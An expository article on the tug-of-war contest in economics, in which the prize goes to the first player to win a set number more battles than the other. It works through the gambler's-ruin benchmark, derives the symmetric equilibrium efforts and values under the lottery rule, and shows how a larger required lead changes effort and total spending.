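# Contests won by a required lead: equilibrium effort in the tug-of-war and how safe a lead is

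## What a contest with a required lead is

In the economics of contests, a tug-of-war is a series of battles between two players in which the prize goes to the first to win a set number more battles than the other. Deuce in tennis is a familiar example. Under the International Tennis Federation's *Rules of Tennis* (2026), a game is at deuce when each player has won three points. Whoever wins the next point has the advantage, and wins the game by taking the following point too. If the opponent takes that point, the score returns to deuce. A player therefore has to get two points ahead to win, and there is no limit on how long that can take.

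The same rulebook also requires a two-point lead to win a tie-break, which takes at least seven points, and a two-game lead to win an "advantage set", which takes at least six games. In the optional "No-Ad" format, a single point decides the game at deuce, so the required lead falls to one.

After deuce, a player wins the game by getting two points ahead. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, liken deuce to a contest that goes to the first player with an unbroken run of wins, but the likeness is loose. If player A wins the first point after deuce and player B wins the next two, B has won two in a row but holds only the advantage, because B's first point cancelled A's.

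Harris and Vickers introduced the model to economics in 1987, with two firms competing for a patent. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) explains that each firm chooses how much effort to put into research in each round, and that the winner moves one step closer to its goal while its rival moves one step further from its own. Lawsuits are somewhat similar. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, Agastya and McAfee (2006) describe a lawsuit as a line of five stages: the motion to dismiss, summary judgment, the directed verdict, the jury's verdict and the appeal. The plaintiff moves forward by winning a stage, and can appeal after losing one. The fit is rough, since they admit that a plaintiff who loses before the jury finds an appeal hard, but the model captures a dispute in which a side can lose the progress it has made.

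### The rules

Two players, A and B, compete for one prize, here worth 1. The prize goes to the first player to win N more battles than the other, and N is called the margin. A player's lead, i, is their battle wins minus their opponent's, so zero is a tie and a negative number means the player is behind. When A's lead is i, B's is −i. The number of battles already fought doesn't matter, so 2–1 and 12–11 are the same position. They would be different positions in a race, where the prize goes to the first player to reach a fixed number of wins.

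In each battle, both players choose an effort at the same time, knowing the outcomes of all earlier battles. The lead moves one step in favor of the battle's winner, and the contest stops only when the lead reaches N or −N. Each player's payoff is the prize, worth 1 to the contest's winner and 0 to the loser, minus that player's total effort. If the winner's total effort is 0.3 and the loser's is 0.2, their payoffs are 0.7 and −0.2.

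At margin 2 the whole contest fits on a line of five positions, written here as A's lead:

```
 −2  <---  −1  <-->  0  <-->  +1  --->  +2
B wins              tie              A wins
```

The shortest histories that end the contest are AA and BB, where each letter names the winner of a battle. The next shortest are ABAA, ABBB, BAAA and BABB. Every such history has an even number of battles, because the players split each pair (AB or BA) until one of them wins both battles in a pair. There is no longest history, since the players could go on splitting pairs for ever.

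A complete model therefore has to specify what the players get if play never ends, and economists have chosen differently. Deng and colleagues give each player half the prize, minus the effort spent. Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, award no prize, so the players lose what they spent. In Agastya and McAfee's model, endless play is worth zero before subtracting effort and defeat is worth less than zero, so a player near defeat has a reason to fight for a draw. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, avoid the question by considering only strategies that end the contest in finite time with probability 1.

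Häfner and Konrad (2016) point out in *Eternal Peace in the Tug-of-War?* that a tug-of-war between two individuals can have an equilibrium in which both make no effort and neither ever reaches an end of the line. Whether this is possible depends partly on what happens when efforts are equal. In Agastya and McAfee's model, equal efforts leave the lead unchanged, so if neither player makes any effort, the contest never ends.

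### From effort to victory in a battle

The success function is the rule that turns the two players' efforts into each player's chance of winning a battle. Under the simplest one, the lottery rule, a player's chance equals their share of total effort. If A exerts effort x and B exerts effort y, A wins with probability x/(x + y). Efforts of 3 and 1 give A a chance of 3/4, and so do efforts of 0.3 and 0.1. If neither player exerts any effort, a coin toss decides the battle.

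Gordon Tullock's more general function raises each effort to a power r before taking shares, so A's chance becomes xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). The exponent measures how reliably the higher effort wins. With efforts of 3 and 1, A's chance is 1/2 when r is 0, 3/4 when r is 1, 9/10 when r is 2, and above 99% when r is 5. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical treatment of the game, calls the r = 1 case a lottery and notes that r = 0 gives a fair coin. As r grows without limit, the function approaches the all-pay rule, under which the higher effort wins for certain and both players still bear their costs.

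The two rules suit different kinds of conflict. Karagözoğlu and colleagues favor the lottery rule, arguing that weather, a jury's mood or a technical breakdown can let the side that made less effort win a battle. Under the all-pay rule, the side that makes more effort always wins the battle.

Endless play is also much less of a concern under the lottery rule. If both players spend something at every lead short of the required one, each has some chance of winning any battle. From any position, a run of at most 2N − 1 wins by one player ends the contest, and such a run eventually occurs.

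### Values, stakes and equilibrium

How much effort a player should put into a battle depends on what the battle is worth, which depends on everything that may follow it. The continuation value, V(i), is what a player at lead i expects to gain from the rest of the contest, net of future effort. It excludes past effort, which can't be recovered. Its values are known at the ends of the line, where V(N) = 1 and V(−N) = 0.

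A player at i moves to i + 1 by winning the current battle and to i − 1 by losing it, so the stake is V(i + 1) − V(i − 1). At margin 2, a player who is one ahead gets the prize by winning and returns to a tie by losing, so their stake is 1 − V(0). The opponent returns to a tie by winning and is out of the contest after a loss, so their stake is V(0). The same battle can therefore be worth different amounts to the two players.

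The values depend on future efforts, and the efforts depend on the values, so the two have to be found together. The usual solution is a symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing plans while the other's plan stays fixed. "Markov" means that effort depends only on the current lead. "Perfect" means that each player's plan is a best reply from every lead, including leads that are never reached in play. "Symmetric" means that both players use the same rule, so A would spend the same amount when two ahead as B would when two ahead.

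Konrad and Kovenock justify restricting players to strategies that ignore history on the grounds that payoffs add up battle by battle, and that the next position depends only on the present one and on current efforts. Two histories that produce the same lead therefore leave the players with the same contest still to play, however much people care about how they got into a position. If B's effort responds only to the lead, A has nothing to gain by responding to anything else.

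This does not prove that players must behave this way. Each could respond to history because the other does. Agastya and McAfee mention one such arrangement, in which both sides hold back under the threat that any attack will restart the war. In their model, the same truce can also hold without the threat. The Markov restriction excludes equilibria that rest on such threats and keeps those in which effort depends only on the position.

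### The coin-flip benchmark

We can first study the victory rule without effort choices by letting a fair coin decide every battle. This problem is much older than the economics of contests. In 1656 Pascal posed a dice game in which a point for one player cancels a point held by the other, and the first to hold twelve points wins. This game is a tug-of-war with a margin of 12, though Pascal's dice favoured one side. Mathematicians now call the general problem the gambler's ruin.

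Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, works through the standard results for a gambler who bets one unit at a time, starting with S and stopping at either M or zero. In a fair game the gambler reaches M with probability S/M, after S(M − S) bets on average. A player at lead i stands N + i steps above defeat, and victory lies 2N steps above defeat. Putting S = N + i and M = 2N gives

- chance of winning the contest from lead i: (N + i)/(2N)
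- expected number of battles still to come: N² − i²

A fair coin leaves the expected lead unchanged. If the lead starts at i and p is the chance that it reaches N before −N, then pN − (1 − p)N = i, so p = (N + i)/(2N).

In a set of lecture slides, Meyer (2012) gives the average number of flips as the initial stake times the intended profit, here (N + i)(N − i), and challenges students to find an intuitive proof. One proof tracks the square of the lead. A flip turns i² into (i + 1)² or (i − 1)², which average i² + 1. The square therefore grows by 1 per flip on average, so going from i² to N² takes an average of N² − i² flips, which equals (N + i)(N − i).

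| Margin | Expected battles from a tie | Winning chance when one ahead | Expected battles from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 11/20 | 99 |

At margin 3, a player who is one ahead still loses one contest in three. At margin 10, the same lead is barely better than a tie. Starting behind lowers a player's chances by the same amount that an equal lead raises them. Agastya and McAfee's lawsuit has five stages between the two ends, which makes it a margin-3 contest with the directed verdict in the middle. The plaintiff begins at the motion to dismiss, two steps behind, and would win one case in six if coin flips decided every step.

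Battles in real contests are seldom like fair coin tosses. The final set between John Isner and Nicolas Mahut at Wimbledon in 2010 had no tie-break, so from five games all it continued until one player led by two games. It ended 70–68, after another 128 games. If each game had been a fair coin toss, the set would have lasted four more games on average, and the chance of it lasting 128 or more would have been about one in nine billion billion. It probably lasted so long because the players took turns serving and the server usually wins the game in professional tennis, so each player kept winning one game out of every two.

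A constant tilt towards one side has the opposite effect. When the margin is wide, a small edge in each battle makes winning the whole contest nearly certain. Norton's example is American roulette, where a bet on red wins with probability 18/38, a little over 47%. A gambler who starts with 50 units and bets one at a time until reaching 100 or zero is in a tug-of-war with margin 50. The gambler's chance of success is about one in 200, compared with one in two for a fair coin, and play lasts about 940 bets on average instead of 2,500.

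Effort creates edges of this kind, and the players choose their effort anew at every lead. With fair coins and no costs, V(i) is the chance of winning, which rises by the same amount at each step, so every battle has a stake of 1/N for both players. When effort is costly, two equal players at a tie each expect half the prize of 1, less their own spending, so V(0) is below 1/2. With a required lead of 2, the leader's stake of 1 − V(0) is then larger than the follower's stake of V(0).

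Harris and Vickers raised several questions, one of which Karagözoğlu and colleagues phrase as "Who exerts a greater effort: the leader or the follower?" The stakes at margin 2 suggest an answer. The effect of a larger margin on effort is harder to guess. Deng and colleagues observe that a more distant prize weakens the incentive to fight for any single step, while a longer contest leaves more battles in which to exert effort. The answers to both questions affect how often a leader goes on to lose. For comparison, if a fair coin decided each battle, a player one step ahead at margin 3 would lose the contest one time in three.

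## Solving for the symmetric equilibrium, step by step

Efforts and continuation values depend on each other, so we first solve a single battle with the two stakes left as unknowns, then find the stakes that are consistent with each other along the line. Under the lottery rule with linear effort costs, the hardest step is solving a quadratic equation.

### Step 1: one battle with given stakes

Suppose winning the current battle rather than losing it is worth D to one player and D′ to the opponent, and they spend x and y respectively. The first player's expected payoff, relative to losing without spending anything, is D·x/(x + y) − x.

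A little extra effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of y/(x + y)² and costs 1 per unit. It pays to add effort until D times that rate has fallen to 1, and the opponent faces the same calculation:

- first player: D·y/(x + y)² = 1
- opponent: D′·x/(x + y)² = 1

Each extra unit raises the chance by less than the one before, so these conditions mark a maximum for both players. Dividing one by the other gives x/y = D/D′, which means that efforts are in the same proportion as stakes. Putting this back into the conditions gives the whole solution, with p as the first player's chance:

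- chance of winning the battle: p = D/(D + D′)
- effort: p(1 − p)·D
- expected gain: p²·D

A player's expected gain is the average winnings, p·D, minus the effort, p(1 − p)·D, which leaves p²·D. With equal stakes, p is 1/2, so each player's effort and expected gain are each a quarter of the stake.

Expected gains differ much more than the stakes do. If D is 0.6 and D′ is 0.2, the first player wins with probability 3/4, spends 0.1125 and expects to gain 0.3375. The opponent spends 0.0375 and expects to gain 0.0125. The first player's stake is three times the opponent's, but the expected gain is 27 times as large, because the ratio of the gains is the cube of the ratio of the stakes.

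Neither player can spend zero in equilibrium. If both did, a coin toss would decide the battle, and either player could turn an even chance into a certain win by spending a tiny amount. If only one spent zero, the other could always spend a little less and still win, so there would be no best amount.

A similar solution exists for other success functions in which only the ratio of the efforts matters. Malueg and Yates (2005), in *Equilibria and comparative statics in two-player contests*, are the source of the one-battle result on which Deng and colleagues build their analysis. Let γ(θ) be the winning chance of a player who spends θ times as much as the opponent, and let γ′ be its slope. Deng and colleagues assume that γ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, that it never gets steeper as θ grows, and that γ(θ) + γ(1/θ) = 1, so that the two players' chances add up. The battle then has exactly one equilibrium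 without randomizing, in which

- the first player's effort is D′·γ′(D′/D)
- the first player's gain, as a share of D, is φ(D/D′), where φ(θ) = γ(θ) − θγ′(θ)

Under the lottery rule, γ(θ) is θ/(1 + θ) and φ(θ) equals (θ/(1 + θ))², which is again p². Efforts are proportional to stakes for every function of this kind.

Tullock functions with an exponent of 1 or less satisfy the assumptions. With an exponent of 1/2 and equal stakes, each player spends an eighth of the stake and has an expected payoff of three eighths. Players spend less than under the lottery rule because effort has less influence on the outcome. With an exponent above 2, the same formula would have each player spend more than half the stake for an even chance of winning it, so both would do better by spending nothing. An equilibrium of this kind therefore exists only under certain conditions, and *Equilibria in rent-seeking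 contests with homogeneous success functions* (Malueg and Yates, 2006) gives a sufficient set of them for symmetric contests.

### Step 2: the value equations

A player at lead i who loses the current battle is left with V(i − 1). The prospect of winning it adds the expected gain from Step 1. If g(i) is the gain share, meaning the expected gain as a fraction of the stake, then

V(i) = V(i − 1) + g(i)·[V(i + 1) − V(i − 1)]

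for every lead from −(N − 1) to N − 1. At the ends, V(N) = 1 and V(−N) = 0.

The opponent, at lead −i, has a stake of V(−i + 1) − V(−i − 1). Under the lottery rule, g(i) is the square of the player's stake divided by the sum of the two stakes. The equation for each lead therefore involves values at both positive and negative leads.

At margin 1, a single battle decides who wins the whole prize. Both stakes are 1, the gain share is 1/4, and V(0) = 0.25.

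Margin 2 has three unknown values. When one player is ahead, the two stakes, 1 − V(0) and V(0), add up to 1. The leader therefore wins the battle with probability 1 − V(0), and the equations become

- V(1) = V(0) + (1 − V(0))³
- V(−1) = V(0)³
- V(0) = V(−1) + ¼·[V(1) − V(−1)]

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives 2w³ + 3w² − 6w + 1 = 0, where w = V(0). The solutions are 1, about 0.186 and about −2.69. A player can always spend nothing, so the value can't be negative. It can't be 1 either, since two tied players can't both expect to win the only prize while spending nothing. So V(0) is about 0.186.

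This kind of substitution soon gets out of hand. Margin 3 has five unknown values and margin 10 has nineteen.

### Step 3: the stake ratio

A better method starts with the stake ratio r, which is the leader's stake divided by the follower's. (Elsewhere, r often stands for Tullock's exponent, which is 1 throughout the worked example.) At a tie the players are in the same position, so r(0) = 1.

The gap between V(i) and V(i + 1) is what a player at lead i would gain by winning the next battle, and also what a player at lead i + 1 would lose by being defeated in it. Calculating the gap both ways links the stake ratio at one lead to the stake ratio at the next.

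Start at lead i, with stake ratio r. The leader's gain share is r²/(1 + r)² and the follower's is 1/(1 + r)². A win would raise the leader's value by the part of the stake that V(i) doesn't already include, which is a fraction 1 − g(i) of it. A loss would lower the follower's value by a fraction g(−i) of the follower's stake. The ratio of these two changes is

[V(i + 1) − V(i)] / [V(−i) − V(−i − 1)] = r·[(1 + r)² − r²] = r(1 + 2r)

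Now consider the same two gaps from lead i + 1, where the stake ratio is s. Here the first gap is what the leader would lose by losing the battle, and the second is what the follower would gain by winning it. Their ratio is

s·s²/[(1 + s)² − 1] = s²/(s + 2)

Both expressions describe the same quantity, so

s²/(s + 2) = r(1 + 2r)

At a tie, r is 1, so the ratio s at lead 1 solves s² = 3(s + 2), which gives s = (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37. Using this value as the new r replaces the 3 with 42.6, and the ratio at lead 2 is 44.5. Repeating the step gives a ratio of about 4,011 at lead 3.

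| Lead | Stake ratio | Leader's chance of winning the battle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.37 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 44.5 | 97.8% |
| 3 | 4,011 | 99.98% |

Once r is large, the next ratio is close to 2r², so at lead 4 it is already about 32 million.

The calculation doesn't use the margin N, because it starts at the tie and works outwards without reference to the ends of the line. A player who is one ahead has 4.37 times as much at stake as the opponent, whether victory is one battle away or ninety-nine. That player exerts 4.37 times as much effort and wins the battle 81.4% of the time. Only the ratio is independent of the margin, since the stakes themselves change with N. Karagözoğlu and colleagues found the same independence in their model, where effort costs are quadratic, and describe the intensity of competition as having "a backward-focus rather than a forward-focus". They call for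 an empirical test of this result.

A lead raises the leader's incentive relative to the follower's because effort is costly. In the coin-flip benchmark, where every battle is worth 1/N to both players whatever the lead, the stake ratio stays at 1. Deng and colleagues write the next stake ratio as the present one multiplied by two factors, which under the lottery rule are 1 + 2r and 1 + 2/s. From a tie to lead 1, these are 3 and about 1.46, and their product is the 4.37 in the table. Both factors exceed 1 because effort uses up part of the gains, so the players' gain shares add up to less than 1. If the shares added up to exactly 1, both factors would equal 1 and the stake ratio would stay at 1.

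### Step 4: from ratios to values

The value equation also shows how fast the values rise along the line. Rearranged, it gives

[V(i + 1) − V(i)] / [V(i) − V(i − 1)] = [1 − g(i)]/g(i)

At a tie the gain share is 1/4, so the step above the tie is three times as large as the step below it. At a lead with stake ratio r, this multiplier is (1 + 2r)/r² for the leader and r(r + 2) for the player who is behind. At leads of 1 and −1, the multipliers are 0.51 and 27.9.

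For margin 2, if the lowest step, from −2 to −1, is one unit, the next is 27.9 units, the third is three times that, or 83.6, and the last is 0.51 times the third, or 42.6. V must rise from 0 to 1 over the four steps, which total about 155 units. Dividing the running totals by 155 gives V(−1) = 0.0064, V(0) = 0.186 and V(1) = 0.725.

A margin of 2 allows a shortcut. The stakes at lead 1 are 1 − V(0) and V(0), and their ratio must be 4.37, so V(0) is 1/5.37, or 0.186. This matches the solution of the cubic equation.

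For margin 3, the multipliers at leads of 2 and −2 are 0.045 and 2,071. If the lowest step is again one unit, the steps are 1, 2,071, 57,703, 173,109, 88,240 and 4,009, which total roughly 325,000. The table gives the resulting values. Each stake is the difference between values two places apart, and effort is p(1 − p) times the stake.

| Margin | Lead | Value | Stake | Effort | Chance of winning the battle |
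|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.0064 | 0.186 | 0.028 | 18.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.719 | 0.180 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.814 | 0.123 | 81.4% |
| 3 | −2 | 0.000003 | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | 2.2% |
| 3 | −1 | 0.0064 | 0.184 | 0.028 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.710 | 0.177 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.716 | 0.804 | 0.122 | 81.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.284 | 0.006 | 97.8% |

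In this model, the leader exerts more effort than the follower, which answers the first of Harris and Vickers's questions. At margin 2, a player who is one ahead exerts effort of 0.123 and the opponent 0.028, both less than the 0.180 each exerted at the tie. The leader's stake rises from 0.719 to 0.814, but the discouragement effect reduces the follower's effort so much that a smaller effort is enough for the leader too.

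The first battle matters a great deal. At margin 2, winning it raises a player's value from 0.186 to 0.725, while losing it lowers that value to 0.0064. If each battle were instead a coin flip requiring no effort, these values would be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.

The rows for margins 2 and 3 look alike because a margin-3 contest contains a smaller contest between leads of −2 and 2. Reaching the upper end of that smaller contest is worth 0.988 and reaching the lower end is worth almost nothing, so the players behave as if they were in a margin-2 contest with a prize of 0.988. Multiplying the margin-2 efforts by 0.988 therefore gives the margin-3 efforts at leads of −1, 0 and 1. Likewise, if the prize were 1,000 instead of 1, every value, stake and effort would be 1,000 times as large, and the chances of winning a battle would stay the same.

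### From single battles to whole plans

The value equations guarantee that neither player can gain by changing effort in one battle and then going back to the rule. For the rule to be an equilibrium, it must also be true that neither player can gain by changing effort in many battles.

In most games the first condition implies the second, a result called the one-step deviation principle. The usual proof requires the distant future to have little effect on payoffs, as it does when players discount later rewards, so it doesn't apply to a tug-of-war without discounting.

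*Colonel Blotto's Tug of War* (Klumpp, 2021) shows the problem in a version where effort has no direct cost but each player has a fixed budget of it. Suppose A spends a third of their remaining budget in every odd-numbered battle and nothing in the others, while B spends half of theirs in every even-numbered battle. They win alternate battles, so with a margin of 2 or more nobody ever wins the contest. But A's budget shrinks more slowly than B's. After enough battles, A has many times as much left as B and can almost certainly win the contest by spreading it over the next few battles. The later A switches to this plan, the better it works, but if A never switches, A earns nothing. The one-step principle does hold in this game, but Klumpp had to prove it separately.

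Karagözoğlu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by considering only strategies that end the contest. The worked example doesn't need this restriction, because a direct argument covers every plan.

Suppose B follows the equilibrium rule and A uses any strategy. Let D be the value V(i) of A's current lead i, minus everything A has spent so far. V(i) is calculated using A's best possible effort in the current battle, so no effort can raise D on average. D starts at V(0), so its average after any number of battles is at most V(0). Since values are never negative, A's chance of having won by then, minus A's average spending, is also at most V(0).

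The only remaining possibility is endless play. B spends a positive amount at every lead, so if A's total spending were limited, A's efforts would shrink towards zero and B would eventually win enough battles in a row to finish the contest. A can therefore keep the contest going for ever only by spending without limit. No finite payoff for endless play would let A profit from that.

### Existence and uniqueness

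For the lottery rule, the four steps are almost a proof. As s rises from zero, s²/(s + 2) rises from zero without limit, so each stake ratio has exactly one positive successor. The ratios fix the relative sizes of the gaps between values, and the two ends fix their scale, so only one rising list of values can satisfy all the equations.

Deng and colleagues prove existence for a wider class of success functions, including some that depend on more than the ratio of the efforts. They consider every list of values that starts at 0 at −N, never decreases, and ends at the prize at N, and in which V(i) and V(−i) never add up to more than the prize. They then revise such a list by working inwards from the two ends, solving the battle at each pair of leads, i and −i. Each battle uses the revised values for the neighbors nearer the ends and the old values for the neighbors nearer the tie. The players'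 expected payoffs in that battle become the new V(i) and V(−i).

The revised list always has the same properties as the original, and small changes to the original produce only small changes in the revised list. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the procedure therefore leaves at least one list unchanged. That list satisfies every value equation, so it describes an equilibrium. The last step is to prove that its values rise strictly from one end to the other.

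A fixed-point argument says nothing about how many equilibria there are. For uniqueness, Deng and colleagues return to functions that depend only on the effort ratio and build the values outwards from the tie, much as in Steps 3 and 4. In general form, the left-hand side of the recursion is

ψ(s) = s·φ(s)/[1 − φ(1/s)]

which becomes s²/(s + 2) under the lottery rule. If ψ always rises with s, each stake ratio has only one possible successor. They prove that it does by rewriting ψ(s) as φ(s) divided by γ(s)/s + γ′(s). The numerator rises with s, and the denominator can't rise, because γ never gets steeper.

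Ewerhart and Teichgräber (2019), in *Multi-battle contests, finite automata, and the tug-of-war*, had already shown that the tug-of-war has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, in which both players make an effort at every lead. Their result covers a larger family of contests, which have a first phase in which no position can occur twice and a tie-breaking phase in which every position short of the end can recur. In a game of tennis, for example, the points up to deuce are the first phase and a margin-2 tug-of-war is the second. A pure tug-of-war has only the second phase.

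Their proof for the tug-of-war needed an extra condition, which Deng and colleagues report as φ(1/θ)/(θ[1 − φ(θ)]) falling strictly as θ goes from 0 to 1. Replacing 1/θ with s turns the expression into ψ(s) for s above 1, so the condition amounts to assuming that ψ rises, which is what the recursion requires. Deng and colleagues have since shown that ψ rises because of the shape of the success function. Under the lottery rule the expression is 1/(θ + 2θ²), which falls as θ rises, so the 2019 result was already enough for the worked example.

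These theorems don't settle whether A and B could follow different rules. The recursion starts from r(0) = 1, which is justified only if the players treat a tie in the same way. Without this assumption, each player needs a separate list of values, the stake ratio at a tie is one more unknown, and the proof no longer shows that only one solution exists. Karagözoğlu and colleagues state that there is a unique Markov perfect equilibrium, without calling it symmetric, but their derivation assumes from the start that each player's values mirror the other's, so it doesn't rule out asymmetric equilibria either. Such equilibria also matter on a line without ends, the setting of *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*.

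### Common errors

The whole prize is the stake in every battle only at margin 1, where each player spends 0.25. If both players treated it as the stake at larger margins too, they would again spend 0.25 per battle, and each would have an even chance of winning any battle. A margin-2 contest would then last four battles on average, so each player would spend an average of 1.00 for an even chance of winning a prize of 1, an expected loss of 0.50. At margin 3, the contest would last nine battles on average and the expected loss would be 1.75. Either player could avoid the loss by never spending anything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

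Another mistake is to forget that the follower has a stake of their own. If the leader's stake is used for both players, the gain share is 1/4 at every lead and each step between values is three times the one before. V(0) then equals 1/(1 + 3ᴺ), which is 0.100 at margin 2 and 0.036 at margin 3, compared with correct values of 0.186 and 0.184. This result also contradicts the assumption of equal stakes, because a V(0) of 0.100 at margin 2 gives the leader a stake of 0.900 and the follower a stake of 0.100.

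Setting the follower's stake to zero gives an error in the opposite direction. The winner of the first battle would then collect the prize without further effort, and V(0) would be 0.250 at every margin. But a follower who could get back to a tie worth 0.250 would have a positive stake, which contradicts the assumption.

The third error is to allow strategies under which play never ends, which produces the stray solution w = 1 in the cubic equation for margin 2. In that solution V(−1), V(0) and V(1) all equal 1. The follower has a stake of 1 and the leader has a stake of zero, so the follower wins the battle with almost no effort and restores the tie. At the tie neither player has anything to gain, so neither exerts any effort and a coin toss decides the new leader, who then loses the next battle. This cycle repeats forever, so neither player ever receives the prize, even though the solution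 gives each a value of 1.

Deng and colleagues rule out this false solution in their proof by requiring that V(i) and V(−i) sum to no more than the prize, which is also a useful check on any calculation. At margin 2, the correct values sum to 0.372 at a tie and 0.732 when one player is ahead, while the false ones sum to 2 in both positions.

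## What a larger required lead does to effort

A larger margin always lowers effort in a single battle at a given lead, but it raises expected effort over the whole contest because there are more battles. In the worked example, raising the margin from 2 to 3 lowers each player's effort at a tie from 0.180 to 0.177. The players' expected combined effort over the contest rises slightly, but it has almost stopped rising by margin 3.

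### Effort at a given lead

The margin-3 contest in the worked example contains a margin-2 contest with a slightly smaller prize, and the same pattern holds at every margin. In a contest with margin N + 1, a player who gets N ahead has V(N) instead of the whole prize, and the opponent has V(−N) instead of nothing.

Each player is therefore sure of at least V(−N), which does not affect effort, and competes for the difference, V(N) − V(−N). Since efforts are proportional to the prize, every effort up to that point equals the margin-N effort multiplied by this difference.

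Raising the margin from 1 to 2 multiplies effort at a tie by 0.725 − 0.006, or 0.719, reducing it from 0.250 to 0.180. Raising the margin from 2 to 3 multiplies effort at a tie by 0.988, and from 3 to 4 by 0.999994. Further increases have almost no effect, and effort at a tie never falls below 0.177. Karagözoğlu and colleagues use the same smaller-prize argument to prove that effort falls at every lead when costs are quadratic.

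### Total effort

The players expect to keep 2V(0) of the prize between them and to spend the rest, so total effort is 1 − 2V(0).

| Margin | Each player's effort at a tie | Expected battles | Total effort, share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.180 | 2.46 | 62.8% |
| 3 | 0.177 | 3.51 | 63.2% |
| 4 | 0.177 | 4.51 | 63.2% |
| 10 | 0.177 | 10.51 | 63.2% |

The limit is 63.23%. Its closeness to 1 − 1/e, which is 63.21%, is a coincidence.

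The margin-2 total can be checked by counting battles. Every battle at a tie gives one player a lead of 1, and that player wins the next battle, and the contest, with probability 0.8139. Otherwise the score returns to a tie. The expected number of battles at a tie is therefore 1/0.8139, or 1.2287, and the expected number with one player ahead is the same, which makes 2.46 battles in all. Together the players exert effort of 0.3594 in each battle at a tie and 0.1515 in each battle with one player ahead. These sum to 0.5109, and multiplying by 1.2287 gives 0.6277, which equals 1 − 2V(0).

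The contest is also much shorter than one decided by coin flips, which would last 9 battles on average at margin 3 and 100 at margin 10. Once somebody is two or three ahead, they win almost all the remaining battles, so raising the margin by one adds almost exactly one battle on average.

Raising the margin from N to N+1 shrinks the prize for getting N ahead, so the players spend less up to that point, but it adds whatever they spend afterwards. At margin 1, they spend 0.500 on the only battle. At margin 2, they spend 0.359 on the first battle and expect to spend another 0.268 after it, so the total rises to 0.628. From margin 2 to margin 3, spending before a player gets 2 ahead falls by 0.008, and spending after that adds 0.012. From margin 3 to margin 4, the loss and the gain are both a few millionths of the prize, and total spending rises by about two millionths.

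At margin 3, the players spend about 69% of their total effort when tied and 30% when one of them is one ahead. They spend the remaining 1% when one is two ahead, although nearly a third of all battles take place at that lead. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* reports that Harris and Vickers also concluded that efforts diminish as the stronger side approaches victory.

### A bound for every victory rule

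Deng and colleagues ask whether a long enough contest could make the players spend the whole prize. Their Theorem 1 rules this out for any contest that can end after a finite number of battles, whatever its victory rule. Let L be the smallest number of battles in which somebody can win, and let φ(1) be a player's gain share when both have the same stake. In any equilibrium, total effort is then less than

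1 − φ(1)ᴸ

as a share of the prize. In a tug-of-war L equals the margin, and under the lottery rule φ(1) is 1/4, so the bound is 1 − (1/4)ᴺ.

The proof tracks the players' combined expected payoff through the contest. Suppose that in one battle A has at least as much at stake as B. A's gain share is then at least 1/4. The combined payoff before the battle is a weighted average of several possible combined payoffs, and A's gain share is the weight on the one that follows a win by A. None of the others can be negative, so the combined payoff before the battle is at least a quarter of what it would be after A won. Because A's stake is at least as large as B's, the combined payoff after a win by A is at least as large as after a win by B. The combined payoff before the battle is therefore at least a quarter of the combined payoff after it, whoever wins.

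At the end of the contest, the players' combined payoff is the whole prize. On the shortest path to that end, it is more than a quarter of the prize one battle earlier, more than a sixteenth two battles earlier, and so on back to the start. At the start it is more than (1/4)ᴺ of the prize, so the players together spend less than 1 − (1/4)ᴺ of it.

The theorem is correct, but its bound is very loose for a tug-of-war. At margin 1, the bound on total effort is 75%, while the true figure is 50%. The gap arises because the proof drops B's payoff and everything else not needed to establish the bound. At margin 3, the bound is 98.4%, and as the margin grows further, it approaches 100% and becomes uninformative.

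Much of the slack comes from using 1/4 as the gain share in every battle. That is correct at a tie, but the gain share is 0.66 for a player who is one ahead and 0.96 for a player who is two ahead. Using these values in the same argument lowers the bound to about 84%. It stays there for every larger margin because the additional gain shares are so close to 1 that multiplying by them changes very little. The general theorem can't use these larger values because it also has to cover victory rules under which total effort does approach the whole prize.

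### A ceiling for every margin

Deng and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, in the tug-of-war, for any success function of the kind they assume, there is a positive number α such that V(0) is at least α times the prize at every margin. Total effort therefore never exceeds 1 − 2α of the prize, however large the margin.

The proof uses the gaps between neighboring values. As in Step 4 of the solution, each gap equals the one below it multiplied by (1 − g)/g, where g is the gain share at the lead between them. Let the gap between V(−1) and V(0) be one unit. Under the lottery rule, the gaps above the tie are then

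- from 0 to 1: 3 units
- from 1 to 2: 1.53 units
- from 2 to 3: 0.069 units
- from 3 to 4: 0.00003 units

and so on. However many of them there are, they add up to less than 4.6 units. Since V(−1) can't be negative, V(0) is worth at least the one unit below it. The whole prize is V(0) plus the gaps above it, so V(0) must be at least 1/5.6 of the prize, or 0.179. This puts a ceiling of 64.3% on total effort at any margin. The true limit is slightly lower only because V(−1) is slightly above zero.

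For other success functions, the proof replaces the exact gaps with larger ones that are easier to add up. While the stake ratio is below any chosen level, it grows by at least a fixed factor with each extra battle of lead. The leader's gain share is therefore safely above 1/2 after a number of steps that doesn't depend on the margin or the prize. From then on, the multiplier (1 − g)/g is below 1, and the gaps shrink at least geometrically, so their sum is finite.

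Under the lottery rule, the leader's gain share already exceeds 1/2 at a lead of 1, where the multiplier is 0.51. Using 0.51 for every later step makes the gaps 3, 1.53, 0.78, 0.40 and so on, which sum to 6.12 units and give a ceiling of about 72%. This ceiling is higher than necessary because the real gaps shrink much faster, but it shows that total effort cannot reach 100% at any margin.

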